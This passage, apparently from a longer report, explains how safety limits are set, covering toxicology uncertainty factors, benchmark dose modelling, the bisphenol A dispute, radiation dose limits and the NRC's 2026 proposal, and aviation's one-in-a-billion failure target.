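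Whether the human factor is large enough depends on whom it is meant to protect. Chiu (2020), in *Recent Probabilistic and Computational Advances in Dose-Response Assessment*, summarizes a reanalysis for the World Health Organization (WHO) of how sensitivity varies between people. For a typical chemical, the median person reacts at 3.4 times the dose that affects a person at the edge of the most sensitive 5%, and a factor of 10 covers this difference for about 90% of chemicals. At the edge of the most sensitive 1%, the typical ratio is 5.7, and a factor of 10 covers the difference for only about 70% of chemicals.

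Some groups need a larger safety factor than the default. Some people inherit a poorly working version of CYP2D6, an enzyme that breaks down many drugs. Protecting 99% of them from chemicals that the enzyme clears would take a factor of 52 for toxicokinetics alone, compared with the default of 3.16. Very young babies also clear many drugs slowly. In a study of 44 drugs, 27% of babies between one week and two months old took more than 3.2 times as long as the average adult to eliminate half a dose, but no older children did. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) does not apply its ordinary limits to infants under 16 weeks.

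Martin and colleagues calculate that a factor of 100 is too small for 15–20% of chemicals when limits are based on rat data. Estimates in other analyses they review range from under 5% to nearly 40%, largely because the analysts chose different distributions for the factors. These results undermine the common belief that 100 represents the worst case, but they are compatible with Renwick's more modest view that 100 is adequate.

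Other data suggest that some traditional factors are too large. EPA's invented example earlier included a factor of 10 because the rats were exposed for only 90 days. EFSA now recommends a factor of 2 instead, provided that the shorter study is reliable and the chemical does not build up in the body. In support, *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,200 rat studies on 436 pesticides, in which NOAELs were similar whether the studies lasted two weeks or two years. Part of the apparent effect of study length had arisen because rats eat less per kilogram of body weight as they grow, so a constant concentration of the chemical in their feed delivers a falling dose. With factors of 10, 10 and 2, the limit for EPA's chemical would be 0.025 milligrams per kilogram instead of 0.006.

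Bennekou and colleagues keep the factor of 100 but ask EFSA to convene an international group to review its scientific basis. They explain that regulators use it worldwide, so changing it would need international agreement.

### Why a smaller study can give a higher limit

The NOAEL depends on the design of the study. In an invented example, two laboratories give rats the same chemical every day for two years and count how many develop kidney damage. One laboratory uses 50 rats per group and the other uses 10. In both, the counts follow the same dose-response curve, rounded to whole animals.

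| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Rats with kidney damage, out of 50 | Rats with kidney damage, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 4 |

In the larger study, chance alone would produce a difference of 2 against 0 about a quarter of the time, so the assessors do not count it as an effect, but it would produce 7 against 0 less than 1% of the time. The NOAEL is therefore 10 milligrams, and dividing by 100 gives a human limit of 0.1 milligrams. In the smaller study, the difference of 1 against 0 is not statistically significant, and only the result at 100 milligrams is. The NOAEL is therefore 30 milligrams, and the human limit is 0.3 milligrams.

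The laboratory that used fewer animals obtained a limit three times as high for the same chemical. On the underlying curve, that laboratory's "no effect" dose damages the kidneys of about 14% of rats. Haber and colleagues (2018) point out in *Benchmark dose (BMD) modeling* that rewarding small studies in this way discourages companies from running larger and better ones.

The choice of doses matters just as much, because the NOAEL must be one of the doses tested. If the larger laboratory had used 1 milligram as its lowest dose instead of 10, the NOAEL would have been 1 and the limit 0.01. Wide gaps between doses can therefore make a limit much stricter than the evidence requires.

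### The benchmark dose

In 1984, Crump proposed an alternative to looking for a dose with no detectable effect. Assessors choose a small effect in advance, called the benchmark response, and estimate the dose that produces it. They fit a curve to the data from all the dose groups, so the estimate can lie between the tested doses.

One of the simplest curves for the share of animals that fall ill at dose d is

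P(d) = g + (1 − g)(1 − e^(−bd))

Here g is the share of untreated animals that fall ill anyway, and b determines how quickly the risk rises with dose. The usual benchmark is an extra risk of 10%, which means that the chemical harms a tenth of the animals that would otherwise have stayed healthy. On this curve, the extra risk is 1 − e^(−bd). Setting it equal to 0.1 and solving for the dose gives

BMD10 = −ln(0.9) / b

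or about 0.105 / b.

In the larger rat study, no untreated animal fell ill, so g is 0. The curve fits best when b is 0.005, so the benchmark dose is 0.105 / 0.005, or 21 milligrams. Somewhat steeper curves also fit the data acceptably. The steepest one within the 95% confidence limit has a b of 0.0067 and gives a dose of 15.7 milligrams. This dose is the BMDL, the lower confidence limit on the benchmark dose, and regulators normally use it as the point of departure. The next table compares the two methods, with all doses in milligrams per kilogram per day.

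| | 50 rats per group | 10 rats per group |
|---|---|---|
| NOAEL | 10 | 30 |
| Human limit from the NOAEL | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| BMD10 | 21 | 25 |
| BMDL10 | 16 | 13 |
| Human limit from the BMDL10 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The smaller study now leads to a lower exposure limit, because its greater uncertainty puts the lower bound further below the benchmark dose. Researchers can raise the exposure limit by collecting better data. The spacing of doses also matters less. If the lowest dose were 1 milligram instead of 10, the larger study's benchmark dose would still be about 21.

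The method also works for effects that vary by degree, such as changes in body weight or blood chemistry. In an illustration by Hardy and colleagues, the fitted response in untreated animals is 8.7 units. A benchmark response of 5% is a rise to about 9.14 units. The curve reaches that level at a dose of 21.5, and the BMDL is 18.

The benchmark dose method starts from a dose that harms up to a tenth of the animals, while the older method starts from a dose with "no observed effect" (the NOAEL). An effect can be large and still go unobserved. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the estimated effect at the NOAEL averages close to 10% for illnesses that an animal either has or lacks, and 5% for effects that vary by degree. Because EFSA's default benchmarks roughly match these effects, it applies the same uncertainty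 factors to both starting points. Switching methods therefore leaves the average level of caution about the same, and the 10% does not reflect a new judgement about how much harm to accept.

### Where regulators differ

Regulators broadly agree that the benchmark dose is scientifically better but disagree about how to calculate it. One difficulty is that several curves may fit the tested doses equally well but give different benchmark doses, and toxicologists seldom understand the biology well enough to choose between them. Since 2017, EFSA has recommended averaging over a set of curves, giving more weight to those that the data support better.

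In 2022, EFSA also adopted Bayesian statistics. Assessors now start with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity in a curve and update it with the data. They can include knowledge from earlier experiments, such as how much liver weight normally varies in untreated rats. The result is a range that contains the benchmark dose with a stated probability. More and colleagues unconditionally require the benchmark method for EFSA's own work, but do not call for a general re-evaluation of older limits.

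In its 2012 guidance, EPA prefers the single best-fitting curve because it is easier to interpret. The agency's software now offers Bayesian averaging across curves, but EPA has published no technical guidance on using it. For effects that vary by degree, EPA suggests defining the benchmark by the spread among untreated animals, while EFSA's default is a 5% change. EPA also excludes curves with an implausibly steep rise at low doses, whereas EFSA warns that strict exclusions can bias the result. These differences can lead the two agencies to derive different limits from the same animal data.

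The United Kingdom's Committee on Toxicity, in *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), is more cautious than either. It recommends using the benchmark dose alongside the NOAEL rather than in place of it. Its members worry that assessors will trust software they do not understand, and will choose data sets that a curve fits well over more informative ones. They also note that many standard studies have too few doses to define a curve, and that the NOAEL may be the only option when harm appears only at the highest dose.

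The objection about study design is the strongest of these. Three dosed groups are enough to fit the one-parameter curve above, but too few to determine which of the 16 curves in EFSA's default set is right. Averaging the curves shows this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. The remedy is to test more doses with fewer animals at each, which would make a benchmark dose more reliable and a NOAEL less reliable. Both EFSA and the UK committee want new study designs. The objection that modelling is subjective is a weaker argument for the NOAEL, because the NOAEL also depends on judgement, as the disagreement over ractopamine shows.

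### Limits that state how many people they protect

A better starting point does not reveal how much protection remains after dividing by 100. The probabilistic method of WHO and of Chiu and Slob addresses this by replacing each fixed factor with a range of plausible values. For a chosen effect size and share of people, the human dose is

human dose = benchmark dose × body-size adjustment / (remaining species difference × human variability)

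In the kidney example, the benchmark dose is 21 milligrams, and dividing it by 4 to adjust for body size gives 5.3. Suppose that, after this adjustment, people are equally likely to be more or less sensitive than rats, and that the difference is within a factor of 3 nine times out of ten. Protecting all but the most sensitive 1% of people requires a human variability factor of 5.7 for a typical chemical, but 42 or more for one chemical in twenty.

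The best estimate of the human dose is 5.3 / 5.7, or about 0.9 milligrams. Combining the uncertainties gives a lower 95% confidence limit of about 0.09 milligrams. At that intake, there is 95% confidence that no more than 1% of people face an extra risk of kidney damage above 10%. If the target allows 5% of people to face such a risk, the limit rises to about 0.24. On the same assumptions, the traditional limit of 0.16 meets the 1% target with about 90% confidence.

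The tenfold gap between 0.9 and 0.09 is uncertainty about this particular chemical, which the traditional factor of 100 does not show separately.

Chiu and coworkers applied the method to about 1,500 combinations of chemicals and effects for which American health agencies had reference doses. With a target of 1% of people, most of the new limits were within a factor of ten of the old ones. The plausible range for the human dose spanned a factor of about 50 when a long-term study supplied a BMDL, and about 100 when it supplied only a NOAEL. The range reached a factor of about 400 when the starting point was the lowest harmful dose in a shorter study. The lack of a BMDL and uncertainty about human variability contributed most to the width of these ranges.

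The precision of "1% of people with 95% confidence" depends on the data behind the ranges. Much of the evidence on human variability comes from tests of medicines on healthy adults. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity follows a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is wrong when a gene makes a distinct group much more sensitive. Martin and colleagues note that the choice of distribution can change the conclusion. Even so, the method lets readers see and criticize assumptions that are hidden in a bare factor of 100. Bennekou and colleagues recommend that EFSA investigate probabilistic methods and say that assessors would need guidance on interpreting the results.

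### Bisphenol A and the choice of endpoint

None of these methods determines which effect a limit should prevent. Bisphenol A, an ingredient of hard plastics and food can linings, shows how much that choice can change the limit. EFSA set a tolerable daily intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight in 2006 and a temporary one of 4 micrograms in 2015. It lowered the limit to 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times below the temporary one, after *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023). Official limits for the chemical have therefore differed by a factor of 250,000. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* notes that this range covers much of the scale from the most to the least toxic substances.

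The new limit is based on a study in which mice exposed to bisphenol A around birth had a higher percentage of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in their spleens. This increase is an intermediate endpoint, a change in the body that may lead to disease but is not itself a disease. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which regulates medicines and their packaging, rejected the new limit. The two agencies explained their disagreement in a joint document, *Report on divergent opinion between EFSA and EMA on bisphenol-A* (2023).

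EFSA argues that a harmful effect need not be an illness. Th17 cells play a part in inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis and some forms of asthma, and drugs that block signals associated with these cells help treat some of these diseases. Later mouse studies found the same increase in Th17 cells at similar doses. EFSA followed a protocol it had fixed in advance, and considered academic studies as well as those that follow official test guidelines.

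EMA accepts that the cells increased but sees no proof that the increase made any animal or person ill. It requires direct evidence that an intermediate change lies on the causal path to a disease. It also cites a large American research programme that found no damage to the immune system at low doses. EFSA replies that the programme never examined Th17 cells in mice, and EMA counters that its rats did not show the effects seen in mice.

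Outside scientists have defended EFSA. *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies* (2024) criticizes earlier assessments for relying on industry-funded studies that followed official guidelines. Such studies can miss harm if the guidelines do not require the relevant measurement. This is a reason to consider academic studies, but it does not establish that more Th17 cells mean more disease.

The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) also rejected EFSA's endpoint. It judged the immune studies inconsistent and chose reduced sperm counts in rats instead, according to a background paper for the UK committee, *Evaluations by Regulatory bodies since the EFSA 2023 Opinion* (2025). One rat study gave a BMDL10 of 26 micrograms. BfR then used the WHO's probabilistic method to set a limit of 0.2 micrograms, a thousand times EFSA's, which it considers protective of 99% of people with 95%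 confidence. Dividing 26 micrograms by the standard factor of 100 would have given 0.26, so the probabilistic method explains very little of the gap between the agencies' limits. Most of the gap comes from the choice of effect and studies, and from how each agency converted animal doses to human ones.

The American FDA found the two rat studies hard to compare, gave more weight to two others that showed no effect on sperm, and kept its NOAEL of 5 milligrams. Dividing that by 100 would give a limit of 50 micrograms, the same as EFSA's in 2006. The UK's Committee on Toxicity (2025) agreed that new evidence required a revised limit but did not think the evidence supported one as low as EFSA's.

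EMA adds that Europeans already have far more bisphenol A in their urine than they would if they kept to EFSA's new limit, and treats this as a reason to doubt the limit. This argument is weak on its own, since a widespread exposure can still cause harm. The objection about causation is more serious, because EFSA acknowledges that it lacked the data to calculate how a change in mouse immune cells translates into human disease. A similar difficulty arose with robots, where a limit set at the onset of pain leaves an uncertain margin before injury. The margin for bisphenol A is even harder to estimate, because no one has shown what increase in Th17 cells, if any, makes people ill. More cell counts in mice would not settle this without evidence linking them to disease.

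Whether an ordinary diet exceeds the limit depends on which limit is used. BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* gives an estimated intake for adults of 130 to 410 nanograms per kilogram a day, adapted from EFSA's 2015 figures. The upper figure is about a tenth of EFSA's 2015 limit, twice BfR's limit and roughly 2,000 times EFSA's current limit.

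## Records of exposed people: radiation dose limits

Radiation limits are based mainly on the later health of people exposed outside experiments, such as survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and nuclear plant workers. Because this evidence comes from people, regulators don't have to extrapolate from animals. But researchers did not choose the doses, and the clearest evidence comes from doses far larger than a worker now receives in a year, so the main extrapolation is from high doses to low ones.

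A dose in grays measures the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. A dose in sieverts adjusts this for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. For gamma rays that reach the whole body evenly, one gray equals one sievert. The average American receives about 6.2 millisieverts (mSv) a year from natural and artificial sources, according to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*

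### Two kinds of harm

A large dose of radiation can kill so many cells that a tissue stops working properly. Specialists call this kind of harm, which includes skin burns, a tissue reaction. It appears only above a certain dose and becomes more severe as the dose rises. Cancer can start from a single damaged cell, so a larger dose makes it more likely but not more severe.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations guide most national rules, based its 1977 limits on this distinction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes this history in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule it proposed in July 2026.

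For tissue reactions, ICRP defines the threshold as the dose that affects 1% of people, much like a toxicologist's benchmark dose for a 1% response. Some people are therefore affected at the threshold, but a limit set well below it should prevent almost all cases.

ICRP assumes that any radiation dose adds some risk of cancer, so only a limit of zero would prevent every case it causes. Any higher limit caps the added risk, and setting one means deciding how much risk to tolerate. ICRP therefore adds a duty to reduce doses below the limit to levels "as low as reasonably achievable", which Americans call ALARA.

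### The atomic-bomb survivors

The Life Span Study has tracked deaths among survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings since 1950. Researchers estimated each person's dose from where they were when the bomb exploded and what shielded them, then compared cancer deaths at different doses. Survivors who were far enough away to receive almost no radiation serve as the comparison group.

In 1960, the records of atomic bomb survivors did not yet show most of the harm from radiation. *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*, a history of the study, reports that the first analyses compared people by their distance from the explosions and found extra leukaemia among those who had been close, but no clear excess of other cancers. Reports in 1964 and 1965 found more deaths from solid cancers (those that form tumours) among heavily exposed survivors, according to *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors*.

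By the end of 2003, 50,620 of the 86,611 survivors with estimated doses had died. Solid cancers caused 10,929 of these deaths, of which the researchers attributed 527 to radiation. The 527 is a statistical estimate, since no test can show which tumours the bombs caused. According to *A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning the health effects*, a review of research on low doses, the study's main results are that a dose of 1 gray raises the death rate from solid cancer by 50% and quadruples the death rate from leukaemia.

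In 2012, Ozasa and colleagues looked for a threshold for solid cancer in the same deaths. Their best estimate was zero, but the data were compatible with a threshold as high as about 0.15 grays. The narrowest range of doses that showed a statistically significant increase was 0 to 0.2 grays. Like a NOAEL, this figure depends on the amount of data. *Effect of follow-up period on minimal-significant dose in the atomic-bomb survivor studies* recommends judging low-dose risk from the whole follow-up period, because longer records also give better estimates of how many cancers would have occurred without the radiation.

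The atomic bomb survivors differ from the people dose limits protect. The survivors received their doses almost instantly, during a war, and the study includes only those who were still alive five years later. A worker usually accumulates a dose over decades, which may give cells more time to repair the damage.

### Nuclear workers

INWORKS, the International Nuclear Workers' Study, addresses this difference directly. It combines the employment, dose and death records of 309,932 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. In results published in 2023, the death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* reports a corresponding increase of 268% for leukaemia, excluding one type with little known link to radiation. Both figures are close to those for the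 bomb survivors.

Few workers received close to 1 gray. The average was about 20 milligrays over a career, which on the fitted line raises the death rate from solid cancer by about 1%. An effect this small could easily result from some other difference between workers, such as smoking. The researchers checked for the influence of smoking by leaving out lung cancer, and the estimate fell only slightly, to 46% per gray. When they included only doses below 100 milligrays, the estimate roughly doubled and became less precise.

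*Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure* (Leuraud, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) used earlier INWORKS data to compare workers with bomb survivors of similar ages. Solid cancer deaths increased by 28% per gray among the survivors and 29% per gray among the workers. This suggests that a slow dose is about as dangerous as a sudden one of the same size, but the confidence interval for the workers ran from 7% to 53%, so slow doses could also be half as dangerous, as ICRP assumes.

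Smaller studies show why researchers had to combine data from several countries. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE* found an increase of 71% per gray among French workers alone, but the interval ran from a 28% decrease to a 180% increase. In *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018) followed 167,003 British workers for an average of 32 years and found an increase of 28% per sievert, with an interval of 6% to 53%. Many of these French and British workers are also in INWORKS, so the two studies do not independently confirm its results.

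Studying more people does not make up for poor dose records. *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea* describes an earlier study of 407,391 workers in 15 countries that found an increase of 97% per sievert. The result lost its statistical significance when researchers removed the Canadian workers, whose doses were uncertain.

### What observation can show at low doses

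About 20% of Americans die of solid cancer. At the commonly used estimate of a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, a dose of 10 mSv would raise this to 20.05%. The table shows how many people a study would need in each of two groups, one with the dose and one without, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Extra dose | Lifetime risk of fatal cancer | People needed in each group |
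|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – |
| 1,000 mSv | 25% | 1,100 |
| 100 mSv | 20.5% | 100,000 |
| 10 mSv | 20.05% | 10 million |

Detecting the added cancer risk from a tenth of the dose requires a study about a hundred times larger, because so many people would die of cancer anyway. Under the rule of three, the study would need to be only ten times larger.

Even a study of 20 million people might miss an effect of a twentieth of a percentage point. If the group with the extra dose smoked slightly less, that could hide the effect, and adding more people would not remove this bias. In a passage that the NRC quotes, ICRP therefore regards studies of exposed populations as generally unable to show whether a few tens of millisieverts cause cancer. They can show that the risk is not much higher than expected, which is useful for setting a limit, but finding no increase at 10 mSv is almost no evidence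 of a threshold.

### The linear no-threshold model

To set limits at doses where observation fails, ICRP assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. This is the linear no-threshold model:

extra lifetime risk = risk per sievert × dose in sieverts

ICRP takes the slope mainly from the bomb survivors, then halves it for most cancers because it expects small or slow doses to have a weaker effect. It also adjusts for how each cancer affects a person's life. The result in its 2007 recommendations is 5.5% per sievert for a population of all ages and 4.1% for adult workers. The figure for workers is lower because it excludes children, who are more sensitive to radiation.

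The biological argument for the model is that a single track of radiation can damage DNA in a way that a cell repairs wrongly. The NRC's staff argued in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if cells repaired all damage at low doses perfectly or if single tracks could do no harm. The body has defences that stop damaged cells from becoming tumours, but some cells escape them. A 2020 review cited by the NRC concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv.

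The model is also convenient. If risk is proportional to dose, an employer can add up doses from different sources without knowing when each occurred, and an extra millisievert adds the same risk for everyone.

*A message to Fukushima* argues that survivors' deaths from solid cancer at medium doses fit a curve better than a straight line, that leukaemia is clearly not linear, and that survivors with low doses had fewer cancer deaths than the comparison group. The first two points support using a lower slope at low doses, which ICRP already tries to do by halving the slope. They do not imply a threshold, because the usual curve still has some risk at every dose. The last point relies on differences too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

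Some critics go further and claim that low doses are beneficial, an idea called hormesis. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes lower cancer death rates in places with high natural radiation, but acknowledges that such places are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. It also describes unusually low cancer death rates around Misasa, a Japanese spa with high levels of radon. When researchers later grouped the inhabitants by the radon levels in their homes, they found no difference between the groups. In 2021, the NRC rejected three petitions based partly on hormesis, citing a lack of convincing evidence.

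Laboratory findings that cells repair DNA and adapt to small doses are a better reason to doubt the straight line, because they make it plausible that the true risk at a few millisieverts is lower than the line predicts. INWORKS gives some reason to suspect that the line instead understates the risk, since its estimate of risk per gray was higher at low doses. The evidence supports proportionality reasonably well down to about 100 milligrays. Below that, the straight line is a policy for dealing with uncertainty, and it would be a mistake to treat its predictions for very small doses as counts of actual deaths.

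### From a dose limit to a tolerated risk

ICRP's limit for workers is 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. At 5% per sievert,

0.02 sieverts × 0.05 per sievert = 0.001

so each year at the limit adds about 1 in 1,000 to a worker's chance of eventually dying of cancer. The death would usually come decades later, so the figure is not the risk of dying during that year.

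The figure of 1 in 1,000 also appears outside radiation protection. In *Risk Assessment* (1983), a study group of Britain's Royal Society judged a continuing risk of death at work of 1 in 100 a year to be unacceptable. The group was less sure about 1 in 1,000. It thought this risk hardly "totally unacceptable" if the worker knew about it, received some benefit in return and understood that everything reasonable had already been done to reduce it.

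ICRP cited this view in Publication 60, the recommendations it adopted in 1990, but it compared several possible limits rather than simply dividing 1 in 1,000 by the risk per sievert. For each limit, it estimated the effects on someone who received the full dose every year from age 18 to 65. At 20 mSv a year, this person would accumulate about 1 sievert and have a 3.6% chance of dying from a cancer caused by the radiation. Such a death would shorten life by an average of 13 years. ICRP judged this barely tolerable. At 50 mSv a year, the chance of death would be 8.6%, which it judged too high.

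The limit fell from 50 to 20 mSv mainly because longer follow-up of the survivors and a new method of estimating their doses had shown that radiation was more dangerous than ICRP believed in 1977. The table uses ICRP's estimate of fatal cancer risk at the time of each recommendation, and its 1990 estimate for the limit that still applies in the United States.

| Limit for workers | mSv a year | Estimated risk per sievert | Added risk from a year at the limit |
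|---|---|---|---|
| ICRP, 1977 | 50 | 1.25% | 0.6 in 1,000 |
| ICRP, 1990 | 20 | 4% | 0.8 in 1,000 |
| United States, current | 50 | 4% | 2 in 1,000 |

ICRP tolerated roughly the same risk in 1990 as in 1977. The NRC adopted most of the 1977 system in 1991, after matching the risk from radiation to the risk of death in other industries. It declined to adopt ICRP's 1990 reduction of the dose limit to 20 mSv, citing its regulatory experience. In 2007, ICRP's Publication 103 revised the risk estimates only slightly and kept the limits.

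The limit for the public is 1 mSv a year. The NRC calculates that 70 years at this limit would raise the lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%.

Real doses are usually much lower than the limits. Over a whole career, the average INWORKS worker received about the dose that ICRP's limit allows in one year. For most workers, the risk depended less on the limit than on how far employers kept doses below it. The Royal Society group made this kind of effort to reduce risk one of its conditions for tolerating a risk of 1 in 1,000.

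### The revised limit for the eye

The lens of the eye has a separate limit because radiation can cause cataracts. ICRP traditionally treated cataracts as a tissue reaction and put the threshold for impaired vision at about 5 grays for a single dose and more than 8 for doses spread over time. Its limit was 150 mSv a year, which adds up to 7.5 grays over fifty years, just below the threshold for spread-out doses.

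Later studies of bomb survivors and of workers who cleaned up after the Chernobyl accident found cataracts at much lower doses. Cataracts can take decades to develop, and many earlier studies had ended before they appeared. In 2011, ICRP lowered the assumed threshold to 0.5 grays and cut the yearly limit for workers to 20 mSv, again averaged over five years.

A worker who received the maximum dose every year would reach the new threshold in just over three years under the old limit and in 25 years under the new one. Over a 47-year career, the new limit would still allow nearly twice the threshold dose. Staying below the threshold for the whole career would require a limit of about 11 mSv a year. The new limit prevents most of the harm only because few people receive the maximum every year.

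The United States still allows 150 mSv a year. An American advisory body, the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, recommended 50 mSv in 2016, but the NRC calls the findings preliminary and adds that the existing limit is less than half of ICRP's new threshold. This comparison is misleading because the limit covers one year's dose, while ICRP also applies its threshold to the total over many years.

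Some research suggests that cataracts have no threshold dose, and the NRC proposes to remove them from its list of examples of threshold effects. If that research is right, no limit on the lens dose could rule out cataracts, and regulators would have to choose a tolerable probability, as they do for cancer.

### The American dispute over the model

In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which described the linear no-threshold model as flawed. The order directed the NRC to reconsider the model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed doses below which no further precautions would be necessary. The NRC had 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to revise its rules (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026).

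The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced a proposal to revise its radiation standards on 1 July 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as potentially the most significant revision of those standards since 1991. The NRC kept the linear model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support. It also concluded that the evidence does not justify a fixed safe dose for cancer. The yearly limits of 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public would remain, but plants could apply for exceptions, and some workers could exceed the yearly limit if they stayed within a multi-year limit.

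The main change is to replace ALARA with specified doses that would trigger specified actions. For example, employers must train workers who are likely to receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor individual doses above 5 mSv, as existing rules already require. For the public, the NRC would accept no further analysis of doses below 0.25 mSv a year. Above that, a plant could decline any measure that costs more than $5,200 for each 10 mSv it prevents, added up across everyone it protects.

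That cost test still depends on the linear model, because reducing small doses would be worth nothing if they were harmless. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, preventing 10 mSv avoids 0.0005 deaths, so the test implies a value of about $10 million per avoided death.

The NRC argues that employers and inspectors now treat ALARA as a demand to reduce doses at any cost. It reports that plants' own spending benchmarks are often well above $5,200. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist whom Pappas interviewed, agrees that "the 'reasonable' part got lost". A numerical test would make decisions more consistent. A plant that spends far more than the benchmark to prevent a tiny dose could probably save more lives by spending the money elsewhere.

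Opponents of the NRC's proposal expect doses to rise. Pappas reports that the current objective for radioactive water from nuclear plants is no more than 0.03 mSv a year to any member of the public, whereas the proposal would require action only at 0.25 mSv. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the NRC is weakening protection even though the agency has confirmed the science behind that protection. David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist who worked on INWORKS, told Pappas that a career at the US limit for workers would add 20 percentage points to the lifetime risk of cancer. Forty years at 50 mSv a year is 2 sieverts, which at 5% per sievert adds 10 points. Richardson's figure implies twice the risk per sievert, which may be because it includes nonfatal cancers or doesn't halve the estimate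 for doses received slowly.

NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the agency is only "removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The agency also told McDermott that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. For cancer, that claim is hard to reconcile with the agency's own proposal, which retains a model with no safe level of radiation and cites evidence that any threshold would be at most a fifth of the yearly limit for workers.

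It is uncertain how much doses would rise. The NRC expects many plants to keep their current practices. It estimates that the industry would save only about $9.5 million a year, which suggests that both the changes at existing plants and the benefits would be modest. The effects could be greater at new reactors, whose designers have not yet decided how much shielding to install. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees, according to the American Institute of Physics.

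Senator Patty Murray asked for more time for public comment, but Nieh (2026) refused, and comments closed on 31 August. In September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) published a schedule that lists the final rule for 17 February 2027, almost three months after the president's deadline.

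## Limits set by tolerable risk, feasibility or convention

Regulators estimated the harm from each sievert of radiation before deciding how much harm to tolerate. Some other respected limits are based on much less evidence about harm. The people who set them started from an accident rate the public already lived with, a risk that seemed too small to matter, or the lowest exposure factories could achieve.

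### One in a billion flight hours

A failure in an airliner's systems is "catastrophic" if it would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the aircraft. Designers try to keep the average probability of each catastrophic failure condition, such as losing all flight controls, to about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. An appendix to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces this figure to the British regulators who certified Concorde.

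In the 1960s, aviation regulators estimated that severe accidents occurred about once per million flight hours, and that roughly a tenth of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore wanted system failures to cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

At first, this target covered all catastrophic failures together, and checking it meant adding up all their probabilities, which proved laborious. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target of 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives each a limit of 10⁻⁹.

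Only the accident rate and the one-tenth share have any basis in experience, and both are rough. The figure of 100 conditions is an assumption, which the FAA calls "theoretical", and dividing the risk equally among them is a convenience. If systems caused a fifth of accidents and an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, the same reasoning would give a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The derivation also relies on a judgement that the accident rate of the time was good enough to be a standard for new aircraft.

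The FAA explains "extremely improbable", the legal term behind the number, as not expected to happen in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average, which fits the description. A hundred such conditions would together cause about nine accidents.

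Flight testing cannot practically verify a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, because under the rule of three it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. But if 1% of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as contaminated fluid, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit.

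For this reason, the FAA expects manufacturers to check that failures are independent, and it does not accept the calculated probability as sufficient proof of safety. The design must also ensure that no single failure is catastrophic. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ does not exempt a failure from this rule if experience indicates that it can happen.

The FAA says its probability values are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed under the combined rules have been acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence that the rules work in combination, but it does not show that 10⁻⁹ works better than 10⁻⁸ would.

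According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators also plan to apply the figure to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. These aircraft have almost no accident record, and they may have many more or many fewer than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. Proposals to use such targets for AI face the same difficulties.

### One in a million

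American regulators often treat an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as the highest they should accept. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, describes asking government agencies, campaign groups and former officials where the figure came from. None of the officials who used it knew. One person suggested it came from the chance of being struck by lightning, and another had assumed it "sounded like such a nice phrase".

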